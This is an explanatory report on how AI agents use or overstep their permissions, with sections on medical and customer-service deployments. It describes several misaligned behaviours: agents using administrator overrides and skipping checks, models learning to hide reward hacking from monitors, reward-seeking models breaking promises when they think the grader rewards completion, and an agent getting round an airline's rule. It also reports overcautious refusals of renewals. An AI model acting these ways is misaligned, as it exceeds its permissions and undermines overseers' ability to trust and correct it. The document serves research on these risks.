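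An agent that has gotten unrelated errors from two ordinary tools can reasonably suspect that something is wrong with the ordinary route. If it then uses the administrator's override, the overall rate counts that the same as going straight for the override. Real errors also don't reliably clear on the second attempt. Even so, an administrator's powers are a poor way to fix a lost connection, and repair agents on live systems are usually called in because something has failed.

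Most models were especially likely to use administrator powers or skip a validation step, and least likely to choose a tool that affected more users or systems than the task required. LLaMA-3.1-8B, for example, overstepped in 74.1 per cent of the scenarios that offered a way around safety checks and 28.3 per cent of those that offered a tool with a wider reach. Yang and colleagues suggest the models tend to choose tools that directly remove an obstacle.

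The results suggest that agents don't inevitably seek more access as they become more capable. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 were among the strongest models tested and among the most restrained. Qwen3.5-397B, with about fifty times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, chose broad tools about half as often. But it still chose them almost four times as often as GLM-5, so size alone does not explain the differences. The developers also trained their models differently, and the benchmark can't separate the effects of training from those of capability.

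The benchmark measures what an agent does when it has a choice of tools. It does not test whether a capable agent can do difficult work with little access, because Yang and colleagues chose tasks for which the narrow tools were enough.

### Why general safety training did not carry over

Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests. Yang and colleagues tested whether this kind of training also makes agents more careful with powerful tools. They trained two small models with AgentAlign, a method that uses examples of harmful and harmless tool use, then measured harmful behaviour on a benchmark called AgentHarm and over-privileged choices on their own benchmark.

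| Model | Harmfulness score | Refusals of harmful requests | Over-privileged choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 67.4% | 0.0% | 68.8% |
| Ministral-8B with AgentAlign | 10.5% | 79.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with AgentAlign | 6.7% | 85.8% | 60.7% |

Both models became much safer by the usual measure. Ministral also became slightly more careful about which tools it used, but Qwen became less careful.

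A likely reason is that the two benchmarks require different judgements. A model that refuses to help with fraud has learned to recognise a bad request. The requests in ToolPrivBench are harmless, such as enrolling a student in a course, and the agent has permission to use all six tools. It has to notice that one permitted way of doing the task exposes more than another. This doesn't explain why Qwen got worse, and two small models are too few to show that safety training usually has this effect. But a low harmfulness score is not enough to show that an agent uses its permissions sparingly.

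### Teaching the preference directly

The simplest remedy is to write the rule into the agent's instructions. Yang and colleagues told agents to prefer narrow tools, to avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and to retry at the same permission level before moving up. The agents made fewer over-privileged choices, but the instructions had less effect after narrow tools failed.

The researchers then trained three small Qwen models in two stages. In the fine-tuning stage, each model learned from 1,994 worked examples written by a much larger model. The examples showed how to compare the tools' permissions, tell whether a tool had failed temporarily or could not do the job, and stay with the narrow tools where possible.

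In the reinforcement learning stage, the models practised on 1,199 new requests without worked answers. The reward put the possible outcomes in order:

| What the agent did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finished the task using only narrow tools | 1 |
| Tried every narrow tool before using a broad one | 0.3 |
| Did not finish, but used no broad tool | 0.1 |
| Used a broad tool before trying every narrow one | −1 |

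A small adjustment for length and efficiency could change these values, but never enough to rank a premature use of a broad tool above any other outcome. The agent therefore scored higher for leaving a task unfinished than for finishing it with an unnecessary override. This preference is sensible when the task is to correct the date on a news article, but perhaps not when it is to restore a hospital's network.

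The training method was group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. DeepSeek later used it to train its R1 reasoning model, as Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, recounts. The model makes several attempts at the same request, eight in this case, and GRPO scores each attempt against the others. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

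Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose five of the eight attempts finish with narrow tools, one tries all the narrow tools before using a broad one, and two go straight to a broad tool. The rewards average about 0.41, with a standard deviation of about 0.85. The advantage is 0.69 for each of the five, −0.13 for the attempt that tried the narrow tools first, and −1.67 for each of the two that went straight to a broad tool. The −0.13 is slightly negative because the first five attempts showed that a broad tool was unnecessary. If every other attempt had gone straight to a broad tool, the attempt that tried the narrow tools first would have had the highest score, and training would have encouraged it.

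If all eight attempts earn the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing about which actions to prefer. This may be partly why the training includes worked examples. When Yang and colleagues skipped the worked examples for one model, its rewards fell close to zero and stayed there, probably because it could not yet use tools well enough to succeed by chance.

### What the training changed

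After both stages, Qwen3-8B made over-privileged choices in 27.0 per cent of scenarios, down from 64.9 per cent. The final rate was 39.7 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 18.9 per cent for a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason at greater length. The training also needed little hardware by the standards of the field, since the reinforcement learning ran on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

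Training hardly changed the models' general ability. Qwen3-8B went from 81.6 to 81.3 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 96.0 to 95.0 per cent on school mathematics problems. Its score on a test of choosing tools rose slightly, but Qwen3-4B fell from 79.4 to 76.1 per cent on the same test, the largest loss. The tests are mostly exam questions, so they are weak evidence about whether the trained agents could still complete a long and messy job.

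In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to correct an article's publication time, and the usual tool reports that the system is down for maintenance. The original Qwen3-4B reasons that an administrator's override might still work, and uses it. The trained version also considers the override but notes that the user may not have administrator rights. It submits an ordinary correction request, which times out, then submits it again and succeeds.

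The new requests did not overlap with the benchmark, but they came from the same kind of simulation. In both, narrow tools always failed on the first call and broad tools never did. A model could therefore improve its score a good deal just by learning to repeat a failed call, which is useful but does not require weighing how much access a job needs. A harder test would include narrow tools that stay broken and broad tools that are the right choice.

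After training, Qwen3-8B still overstepped in 147 of the 544 scenarios. It did better than the untrained Qwen3.5-397B, but much worse than Claude 4.6 Sonnet. If the owner had removed the broad tools, the figure would have been zero, and every task would still have been possible because the scenarios were designed not to require those tools. Training is therefore most useful where an owner can't remove the broad tools because some tasks need them.

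### A limit on average cost

Yang and colleagues chose a fixed penalty for misusing a broad tool. Constrained reinforcement learning works differently. The developer decides how much misuse to tolerate, and the training software adjusts the penalty to meet that target. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, R the reward it earns on a task, and C the cost, such as the number of times it uses access it does not need. The agent should

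maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E means the average over tasks and d is the highest average cost the developer will accept. A standard approach combines the two parts in a single expression called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), with λ ≥ 0

Here λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. During training, the agent learns to increase R − λC, and the software periodically adjusts λ. It raises λ if the average cost is above d and lowers it, though never below zero, if the average cost is below d.

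Iyer and Babu use a penalty of this kind without any training. Their software uses it to choose which route to a goal to offer an agent. Every step adds 1 to a route's penalty, and a step that is irreversible or visible to outsiders adds another 4λ. A route that deletes a file in one step therefore has a penalty of 1 + 4λ, while a route that searches, reads and verifies has a penalty of 3. The software chooses the safer route once λ exceeds 0.5. At the default λ = 2, it would accept seven extra harmless steps to avoid one irreversible step.

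A bound on average cost does not guarantee anything about a single action. Suppose C is 1 when the agent misuses its access during a task and 0 otherwise, and the developer sets d at 0.01. The agent may then misuse its access in 100 out of 10,000 tasks, and these need not be spread evenly. If 1 per cent of its tasks occur during outages, it could misuse its access in all of them and still meet the target. ToolPrivBench suggests that agents tend to overstep when something has failed.

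Average damage can also be low despite rare disasters. If one task in 100,000 causes 1,000 units of damage and the rest cause none, the average is again 0.01.

The bound does limit how often costly events happen. When costs can't be negative, Markov's inequality gives

P(C ≥ c) ≤ d / c

so with d at 0.01, the chance of misuse in a randomly chosen task is at most 1 per cent. An agent that handles 500 independent tasks a day at that rate would still misuse its access at least once on more than 99 per cent of days.

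Setting d to zero does not rule out misuse, because developers can only estimate the average from a sample. If an agent gets through 3,000 test tasks without misusing its access, its true rate of misuse could still be about 0.1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The estimate also applies only to tasks like those in the sample, and an attacker will look for different ones. A developer can instead constrain the worst outcomes, for example by capping the chance of any loss above a certain size. This suits high-stakes work better, but it still limits only the probability of harm, whereas withholding a permission blocks every call that needs it.

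### Penalties that teach concealment

Any reward or penalty also depends on detecting the misuse. This is easy in ToolPrivBench because every tool is already labeled as narrow or broad. In ordinary work, a person or another model has to judge whether a shell command needed the access it used, and will sometimes be wrong.

Training an agent against a fallible monitor can make it better at evading that monitor. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) discusses this problem in reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Developers often use a monitor to flag such attempts and then penalise them. The penalty discourages cheating that the monitor detects, but undetected cheating still earns the full reward, so the model learns to do more of it. A monitor that was useful early in training may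 therefore catch little by the end.

Their alternative, called GRAFT, confines what the model learns from the flagged attempts to a separate set of added parameters, which the developer removes after training. It doesn't penalise these attempts or otherwise let the monitor's verdict affect the reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding them. Removing the added parameters can also eliminate cheating that the monitor missed, presumably because the detected and undetected kinds are similar enough that the model stores much of what it learns about both in the same place.

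The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026), reports that the method worked on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, in tests where ordinary penalties had taught the models to cheat undetected. A 32-billion-parameter model also learned from records of a stronger model's work that included cheating, without learning to cheat. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments used small models and simple monitors, so it is too early to rely on GRAFT for a powerful agent.

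An agent could cheat undetected on permissions by avoiding the tools labelled "administrator" and getting the same effect in a way the checker does not recognise. The agents that edited a project file when they couldn't find the command for deleting stored files did something similar, without being trained to. Training that penalised only the command would have rewarded them for editing the file instead.

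### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Training for one narrow behaviour can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. It did so about a fifth of the time on a set of questions chosen to reveal the effect, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

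A comparison model learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the code itself was not the cause. The misalignment seems to have come from examples in which writing the code amounted to deceiving the user.

Later work found that reward hacking can have a similar effect. This makes the problem more pressing, because models can learn to cheat without anyone giving them bad examples. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes research in which developers addressed this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This technique, called inoculation prompting, significantly reduced misbehaviour on every test the researchers used. The result fits Betley's comparison, because a model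 that cheats with permission has less reason to learn that it is the sort of system that breaks rules.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call inoculation prompting only a partial remedy, citing newer work in which models still generalised badly. Using it to teach an agent to respect its permissions is also difficult, because it requires telling the agent that overstepping is fine.

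These findings affect how a company should choose its training examples. Suppose it fine-tunes a support agent on records of how its staff closed tickets, and some employees saved time by borrowing a colleague's administrator login. The agent might learn to misbehave in other tasks too. Nobody has shown that training on careless use of permissions has this effect, as training on insecure code did, but the two share the feature that seems to matter, which is acting against the wishes of the people the agent works for.

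Training a model to behave well in some situations may also improve its behaviour in others. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic situations, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), improved a model's behaviour on several alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce this result. After 100 steps of GRPO, the open model GPT-OSS-20B showed similar improvements and also became better at resisting prompts that told it to play a harmful character. The effect was much weaker on other models, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for newer models or because those models had less room to improve.

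This offers some hope that an agent trained to respect limits in one setting will respect them in others. But the AgentAlign result is a reason for caution, because a model learned to refuse harmful requests without becoming more careful with its tools.

### Agents that learn what the grader wants

An agent that uses narrow tools throughout its training may have learned to value restraint, or it may have learned that whoever grades its work dislikes broad tools. It would earn the same reward in either case, and its behavior would differ only where it believed that the grader wanted something else or that nobody was grading.

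Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it thinks about its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without doing this, for example by picking up good habits. To distinguish the two cases, they changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed.

Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been unreliable, because capable models may recognise the set-up as a test. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 about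 such a conflict in the prompt, it decided it was being tested and sided with the user.

They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
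| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. When they led it to think honesty would be rewarded, it was honest 91 per cent of the time. On coding style, the late versions were also more likely than the early ones to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied between tests.

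Training a model to cheat on tests made it shift its behaviour much further towards the grader's preference. On average, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted by 33 percentage points, and a version trained to cheat shifted by 86.

Developers usually fix an unwanted habit by adding training tasks that penalise it. Højmark and colleagues explain that this may fail with reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will also score well on the new tasks, leaving the training nothing to penalise. The training may only update the model's beliefs about what graders reward.

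For an agent with broad permissions, this means good results in training could depend on the agent expecting someone to check. Such an agent might use only its narrow tools when it expects restraint to count, but use an administrator's override on a job where it expects only speed to count. This is a prediction, because nobody has run the promise test with narrow and broad tools. It would also be a mistake to apply the 87 per cent figure to models people use today, because the o3 versions were unfinished and had no safety training.

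In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally considered, unprompted, how its actions might affect its later training. In the examples they examined, it seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared. But a model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended.

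### Varied and narrow training

Whether a model becomes reward-seeking may depend on how varied its training is. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a simple account in which training strengthens a way of thinking to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training reinforces, and ways of thinking that were more likely at the start have an advantage.

If a model makes 100,000 attempts spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn rewards on at most 100 of them. The general strategy of working out what each grader checks, and doing that, can earn rewards on all 100,000. With only ten kinds of task, each trick could earn rewards on 10,000 attempts, so the general strategy would have a much smaller advantage.

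*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough. Diverse training can also favour useful skills such as arithmetic, because they too work across many kinds of task.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a formal framework that could help test such hypotheses. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces it as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Most arguments about those pressures have so far been qualitative.

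Leading models already get very varied training. Lambert estimates that they train in around a million agent environments, and says that reinforcement learning now generally uses more computing power than pretraining.

Training an agent for a single domain may not avoid the problem. One might infer from the toy model that it would, but this is not one of the model's findings. A company that builds a domain-trained agent normally starts with a general model, which may already be reward-seeking, and a short period of narrow training may do little to change that. Narrow training also gives the agent far more practice with one grader, and so more chances to find that grader's faults. In the example above, cutting the number of tasks from 1,000 to ten made each local trick a hundred times more rewarding.

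A trick that works in only one domain may be easier for testers to find than a general habit of pleasing graders, but Betley's experiment shows that narrow training can also change behavior in other domains. However, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it "far from certain" that models will develop such motives, especially if developers use techniques such as inoculation prompting.

Researchers could test the inference directly by training some copies of one general model on a single domain and others on many, with the same amount of computing, and then giving every copy the promise test. A version of that test with narrow and broad tools would also show whether an agent keeps to its limits when it believes it will be graded only on finishing the task.

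## Limited, domain-trained agents in high-stakes work

An agent trained to respect its limits will still sometimes exceed them, and even if it never did, it could do its permitted job badly. Where errors can cause deaths or large financial losses, the decision to use such an agent depends on how often it errs, how much harm an error does, and what would happen without it. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where two projects have each given an AI system a narrow role and published results. Google tested a system that questions patients but may not advise them, and the US state of Utah is testing one that renews existing prescriptions.

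### Taking a history without giving advice

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of Google's medical system AMIE. It interviews patients by text chat but is not allowed to tell them what is wrong or what to do about it. A primary care doctor reads its notes later and decides what the patient hears.

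The system divides the work among three agents. The first interviews the patient about their history, lists possible diagnoses, asks questions to distinguish between them, and then asks the patient to correct its summary. The second screens each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains individual medical advice, making up to three attempts. The third writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient. The doctor can edit both, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

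The doctor's control over the final message works like an ordinary permission, because the draft isn't sent until the doctor releases it. The ban on advice during the interview is harder to enforce. The agent needs to send text to conduct the interview, and it could give advice in that text, so removing a tool can't enforce the ban. A model has to judge whether each reply contains advice, and it will sometimes be wrong.

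Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times: once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Each human group had 20 clinicians, who worked under the same ban on advice. More experienced doctors then reviewed the notes without knowing who had conducted the interview, and independent doctors rated the results. An automatic rater scored the diagnoses.

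| Share of cases | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No individual advice during the interview | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE also covered 64.2 per cent of the warning signs that examiners considered important, against 40.0 and 51.7 per cent for the two human groups. That still leaves more than a third that it missed.

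Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the clinicians. Doctors don't normally work by text chat or withhold their opinion from the patient, and the clinicians in the study had to do both. The results are good evidence that a system in this narrow role can do useful work, but they don't show that it would outperform an ordinary clinic.

### What the reviewing doctor added

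However, independent raters considered the reviewing doctor's handling of g-AMIE's cases appropriate only half the time. The problem was most often that the doctor had not edited the notes properly. The doctors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13.

Reviewers check more than the diagnosis. Doctors often added a missing instruction to send the patient for more urgent care, and one such correction could matter more than several small changes to a list of diagnoses. The review also keeps a licensed person responsible for the decision. But the doctor may not catch most of the system's errors.

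Doctors spent about 40 per cent less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than doctors in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. Once the work becomes routine, some of that saving could come from less careful review. A doctor who accepts 93 per cent of drafts is in much the same position as a programmer who approves nearly all of Claude Code's prompts. The 20 reviewers handled 180 consultations, an average of about nine each, which is too few to show how attentively a doctor would read after hundreds of cases.

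### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's trial, which began in January 2026, is designed to remove the doctor in stages. It uses an AI system from a company called Doctronic that renews prescriptions online for $4 each. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it to that patient and it appears on an approved list. The system may not start a new medicine or change a treatment.

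According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the list has about 190 common long-term medicines. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

Patients first prove their identity through an outside service and photograph the label or bottle. The system matches the name, then searches Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a more recent prescription. It asks about the patient's health and passes the request to a doctor if it finds a problem.

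In the first phase, a doctor must authorise every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Deseret News (2026) reports that this phase lasts until the system has refilled at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes. Accounts of the next phase differ. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) says doctors will review the next 1,000 requests in each class after the renewals have gone out, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10 per cent sample. Later, doctors will check only occasional cases.

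The system's access to information is also narrow, which may cause errors. A dispensing record shows which medicines a patient collected, but a full medical record could also show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy, or a doctor's decision to stop the drug. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, who found no public evidence that Doctronic's system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes, and who wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Asking patients may not supply the missing data, because a patient with failing kidneys may not know about them.

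Utah's AI office considered requiring Doctronic to have access to patients' medical records and decided against it. By one estimate in the office's memo, 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement could shut out many of the people the service is meant to help. The office instead recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline both.

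The office also argued that other services renew prescriptions with little information. For example, a pharmacist in Utah may give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. But the memo concedes that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service covers.

Choosing the approved list was also harder than expected. After doctors and pharmacists objected, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, it proposed questions about bleeding before each refill, a first supply limited to 30 days, a doctor's visit after about 90 days, and current laboratory results on file. The laboratory requirement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the list already excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. The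 office had consulted clinical experts before the launch, so even a careful attempt to apply least privilege can need correction once more people examine it.

### The first results from Utah

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, Fierce Healthcare reports. Doctors reviewing those recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. A second doctor looked at cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one doctor approved 97 per cent of all the recommended renewals. In the other 28 per cent, the system declined to renew and passed the request on. Doctors called 31 per cent of these decisions overly cautious.

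For every 1,000 cases, those rates would mean:

- 720 recommended renewals, of which about 65 worried the first doctor and about 22 satisfied neither
- 280 cases passed to a doctor, of which about 87 were needlessly cautious

The 97 per cent figure is generous because it counts cases where the two doctors disagreed in the system's favour, even though the first may have noticed something the second missed. The reviewing doctors also worked with Doctronic. But doctors disagree about renewals too, so the system could not have scored 100 per cent however good it was.

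Reporters later obtained figures for January to September. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests in that period and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The published figures don't show why the rest were not completed. Some may have been for drugs that were not on the list, or patients may have given up partway. In 13 reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they make up more than 2 per cent of that group. Doctors could still stop these renewals, so they are better evidence of how the system would behave on its own than of harm to patients.

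Doctronic reports no adverse events. With 600 renewals and no injuries, the true rate of injury could still be as high as 0.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. There have also been too few renewals for the trial to move on as planned. If the threshold of 250 counts completed refills, at most two of the nine drug classes could have reached it by the end of September.

There is even less evidence of benefit. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence that patients were better off. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses that a malicious user could exploit, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. So far, the trial shows that a tightly limited system can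 handle some routine requests with a doctor's backing, but it provides very little evidence about what will happen once the doctor is no longer involved.

### Specialised and general models

g-AMIE's results also say little in favour of domain training, because the system runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model, and Google's researchers shaped its behaviour largely through prompts. Whether a specialised model would do better has been in dispute since large language models appeared.

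Early evidence favoured specialised models. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that clinical models with 345 million parameters, small even then, substantially outperformed much larger general models given only a prompt and a few examples.

General models soon overtook some well-known specialist models. In 2023 Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on a large collection of financial documents. Within months, other researchers found that GPT-4, with no special financial training, did better on several of the same tests. Later that year, Microsoft researchers used a prompting method called Medprompt to raise GPT-4's score on a set of US medical exam questions to 90.2 per cent. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had trained specifically for medicine, had scored 86.5 per cent.

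*Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) found that small general models also tended to beat small medical ones, particularly at answering questions. It still concluded that hospitals have good reason to develop models for particular high-value tasks, since a general model might miss how much more serious "abdominal pain with guarding" is than ordinary abdominal pain.

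The strongest recent case for specialized models comes from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. In late 2025, its researchers described Lang1, a family of models trained on the hospitals' records and web text. They tested the models on predictions such as whether a patient would return within 30 days or an insurer would refuse a claim. After fine-tuning on these tasks, a version with one billion parameters beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size.

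These results are reasonably consistent. Medical exams test textbook knowledge, which is already in a general model's training data. Hospitals don't publish their admission notes or their history with insurers, so a model can learn from them only if a hospital provides them. Domain training is therefore most likely to help where the useful knowledge is private and the hospital can check predictions against outcomes.

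But Lang1 makes predictions and does not act on them, so it is weak evidence about agents. In the comparison so far, general models use tools with more restraint. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer narrow tools, but it still chose needlessly powerful ones about ten times as often as Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which did not have that training. Betley's insecure-code experiment showed that narrow fine-tuning can also have side effects outside its domain. A hospital might do best to have a specialised model make a prediction and a capable general model with few permissions decide what to do with it.

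### Serving customers under fixed rules

Customer service has lower stakes, but it directly tests whether an agent can be useful with a fixed set of tools and rules. In τ-bench, which the software company Sierra introduced in 2024, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. It has tools for looking up and changing orders or bookings, and a written policy on what it may do. The benchmark compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one, so an agent that issues the wrong refund fails even if it was polite to the customer.

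GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks. It was also inconsistent, succeeding in all eight runs on fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks.

Agents have since improved greatly, although the rules are no looser. A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added a phone company whose customers must also do some things themselves, such as changing a setting on their phone. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 99.3 per cent of the phone company's tasks and 91.9 per cent of the shop's. For this kind of work, greater capability made agents more useful with the same narrow tools, which is good evidence against the claim that useful agents need ever broader permissions.

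A score of 91.9 per cent may still be too low for a bank. If failures were independent, an agent with that success rate would complete eight tasks in a row correctly only about half the time (0.919⁸ ≈ 0.51). The score also doesn't distinguish harmless failures, such as leaving a request unfinished, from harmful ones, such as giving away a stranger's booking.

One of the failures shows how a capable agent can get around a rule while obeying it. The airline's policy forbids changes to its cheapest tickets, and the benchmark counted refusal as the correct response when a customer asked for one. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the policy allowed upgrades, so it proposed upgrading the ticket and then changing the flight. Anthropic presented this as a legitimate and helpful solution, and many customers would agree. To close the gap, an airline would have to rewrite its policy and preferably make its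 booking software block the flight change. In a hospital, a similar discovery might be a useful shortcut or a way around a safety rule, and the agent might not distinguish the two.

### Calculating expected harm

A simple formula gives a first estimate of how much harm an agent will do:

expected harm = N × p × m × L

Here N is the number of actions the agent attempts, p is the share that are dangerous, m is the share of dangerous actions that the checks miss, and L is the average loss from each miss.

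Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions a day and 0.1 per cent of them are dangerous. With the 17 per cent miss rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode on real overeager actions, the number that get through each day is

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.17 = 1.7

If each costs $500 on average, the expected loss is $850 a day.

Training mainly reduces p. If it cut dangerous attempts by 58 per cent, as it cut Qwen3-8B's over-privileged choices, about 0.7 dangerous actions a day would get through instead of 1.7. Better checks reduce m. Permissions can limit L, for example by capping each refund at $100. They can also remove some dangerous actions altogether, as Utah does by keeping controlled substances off Doctronic's list.

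Because the factors multiply, moderate improvements in each can greatly reduce the expected harm. It falls from $850 to about $27 a day with that training, the 6.6 per cent miss rate of auto mode's fast filter, and a loss of $100 per miss. The best argument for combining domain training with tight permissions is that neither has to be perfect.

### Where the formula misleads

The multiplication assumes that improving one factor does not change the others, which is often untrue. In the example, the agent attempts ten dangerous actions a day, and the checks catch 8.3 of them on average. Suppose training prevents five of the ten, all obvious ones that the checks would have caught. The value of p has halved, but 1.7 dangerous actions still get through each day because the miss rate for the remaining five has doubled to 34 per cent. This is more likely when an agent is trained against the same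 checks later used to monitor it.

Adding a second check can help less than expected for a similar reason. Two independent checks that each miss 17 per cent of dangerous actions would together miss about 3 per cent, but if both miss exactly the same actions, the combined rate is still 17 per cent. g-AMIE's interviewer and the agent that screens its replies both run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so they may well share some blind spots.

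Errors can also happen all at once. An average of 1.7 errors a day is about 620 a year. A company might cope with one or two a day, but a single faulty update could cause all 620 on the same day. Human errors are usually more scattered. A tired doctor may overlook a drug interaction for one patient, but a renewal system with the wrong rule will overlook it for every patient taking both drugs until somebody notices.

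The average loss is the hardest of the four to estimate, because a few disasters may account for most of it. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 misses cost $100 each and the other costs $10 million. The average is about $10,100, but someone who examined 300 misses would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing only $100 losses and underestimating the average by a factor of about 100.

A firm limit on permissions is especially valuable here. If the agent could not move more than $10,000, the average loss in this example would be about $110, and the owner would not need to know how often the disaster occurs. Many medical errors have no similar cap. A 30-day supply limits how long a patient takes the wrong medicine, but a single dose can kill someone.

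Finally, p is a stable rate only if nobody is trying to raise it. An attacker who finds one request that works will send it again, and the agent's record with ordinary users is weak evidence of how often that request will succeed.

### The harm of refusing and delaying

An agent that refused everything would have an expected harm of zero by this formula, so the formula needs a second part. Let f be the share of harmless actions that the checks block and D the average cost of blocking one. The total is then

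N × p × m × L + N × (1 − p) × f × D

If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, auto mode's fast filter alone would let through about one fewer of them than the full two-step check, but would block about 809 more harmless actions. Using the filter alone is therefore worthwhile only if missing a dangerous action does at least 780 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. Deleting a hospital's records could easily do that much harm, but reformatting a document probably wouldn't.

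In medicine, a needless block can itself do serious harm. Utah's memo cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. Medical Economics (2026) and Doctronic both cite survey data showing that new patients in large US cities wait an average of about 26 days for an appointment. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets may not be able to wait that long.

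These figures show that delay matters, but they don't measure how much of the harm automatic renewal would prevent. People also skip medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription, but he included patients who cannot afford the medicine. A quick renewal can also replace a visit the patient needed. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, often finds after six months that a patient's condition has changed, according to Nonalgorithmic.

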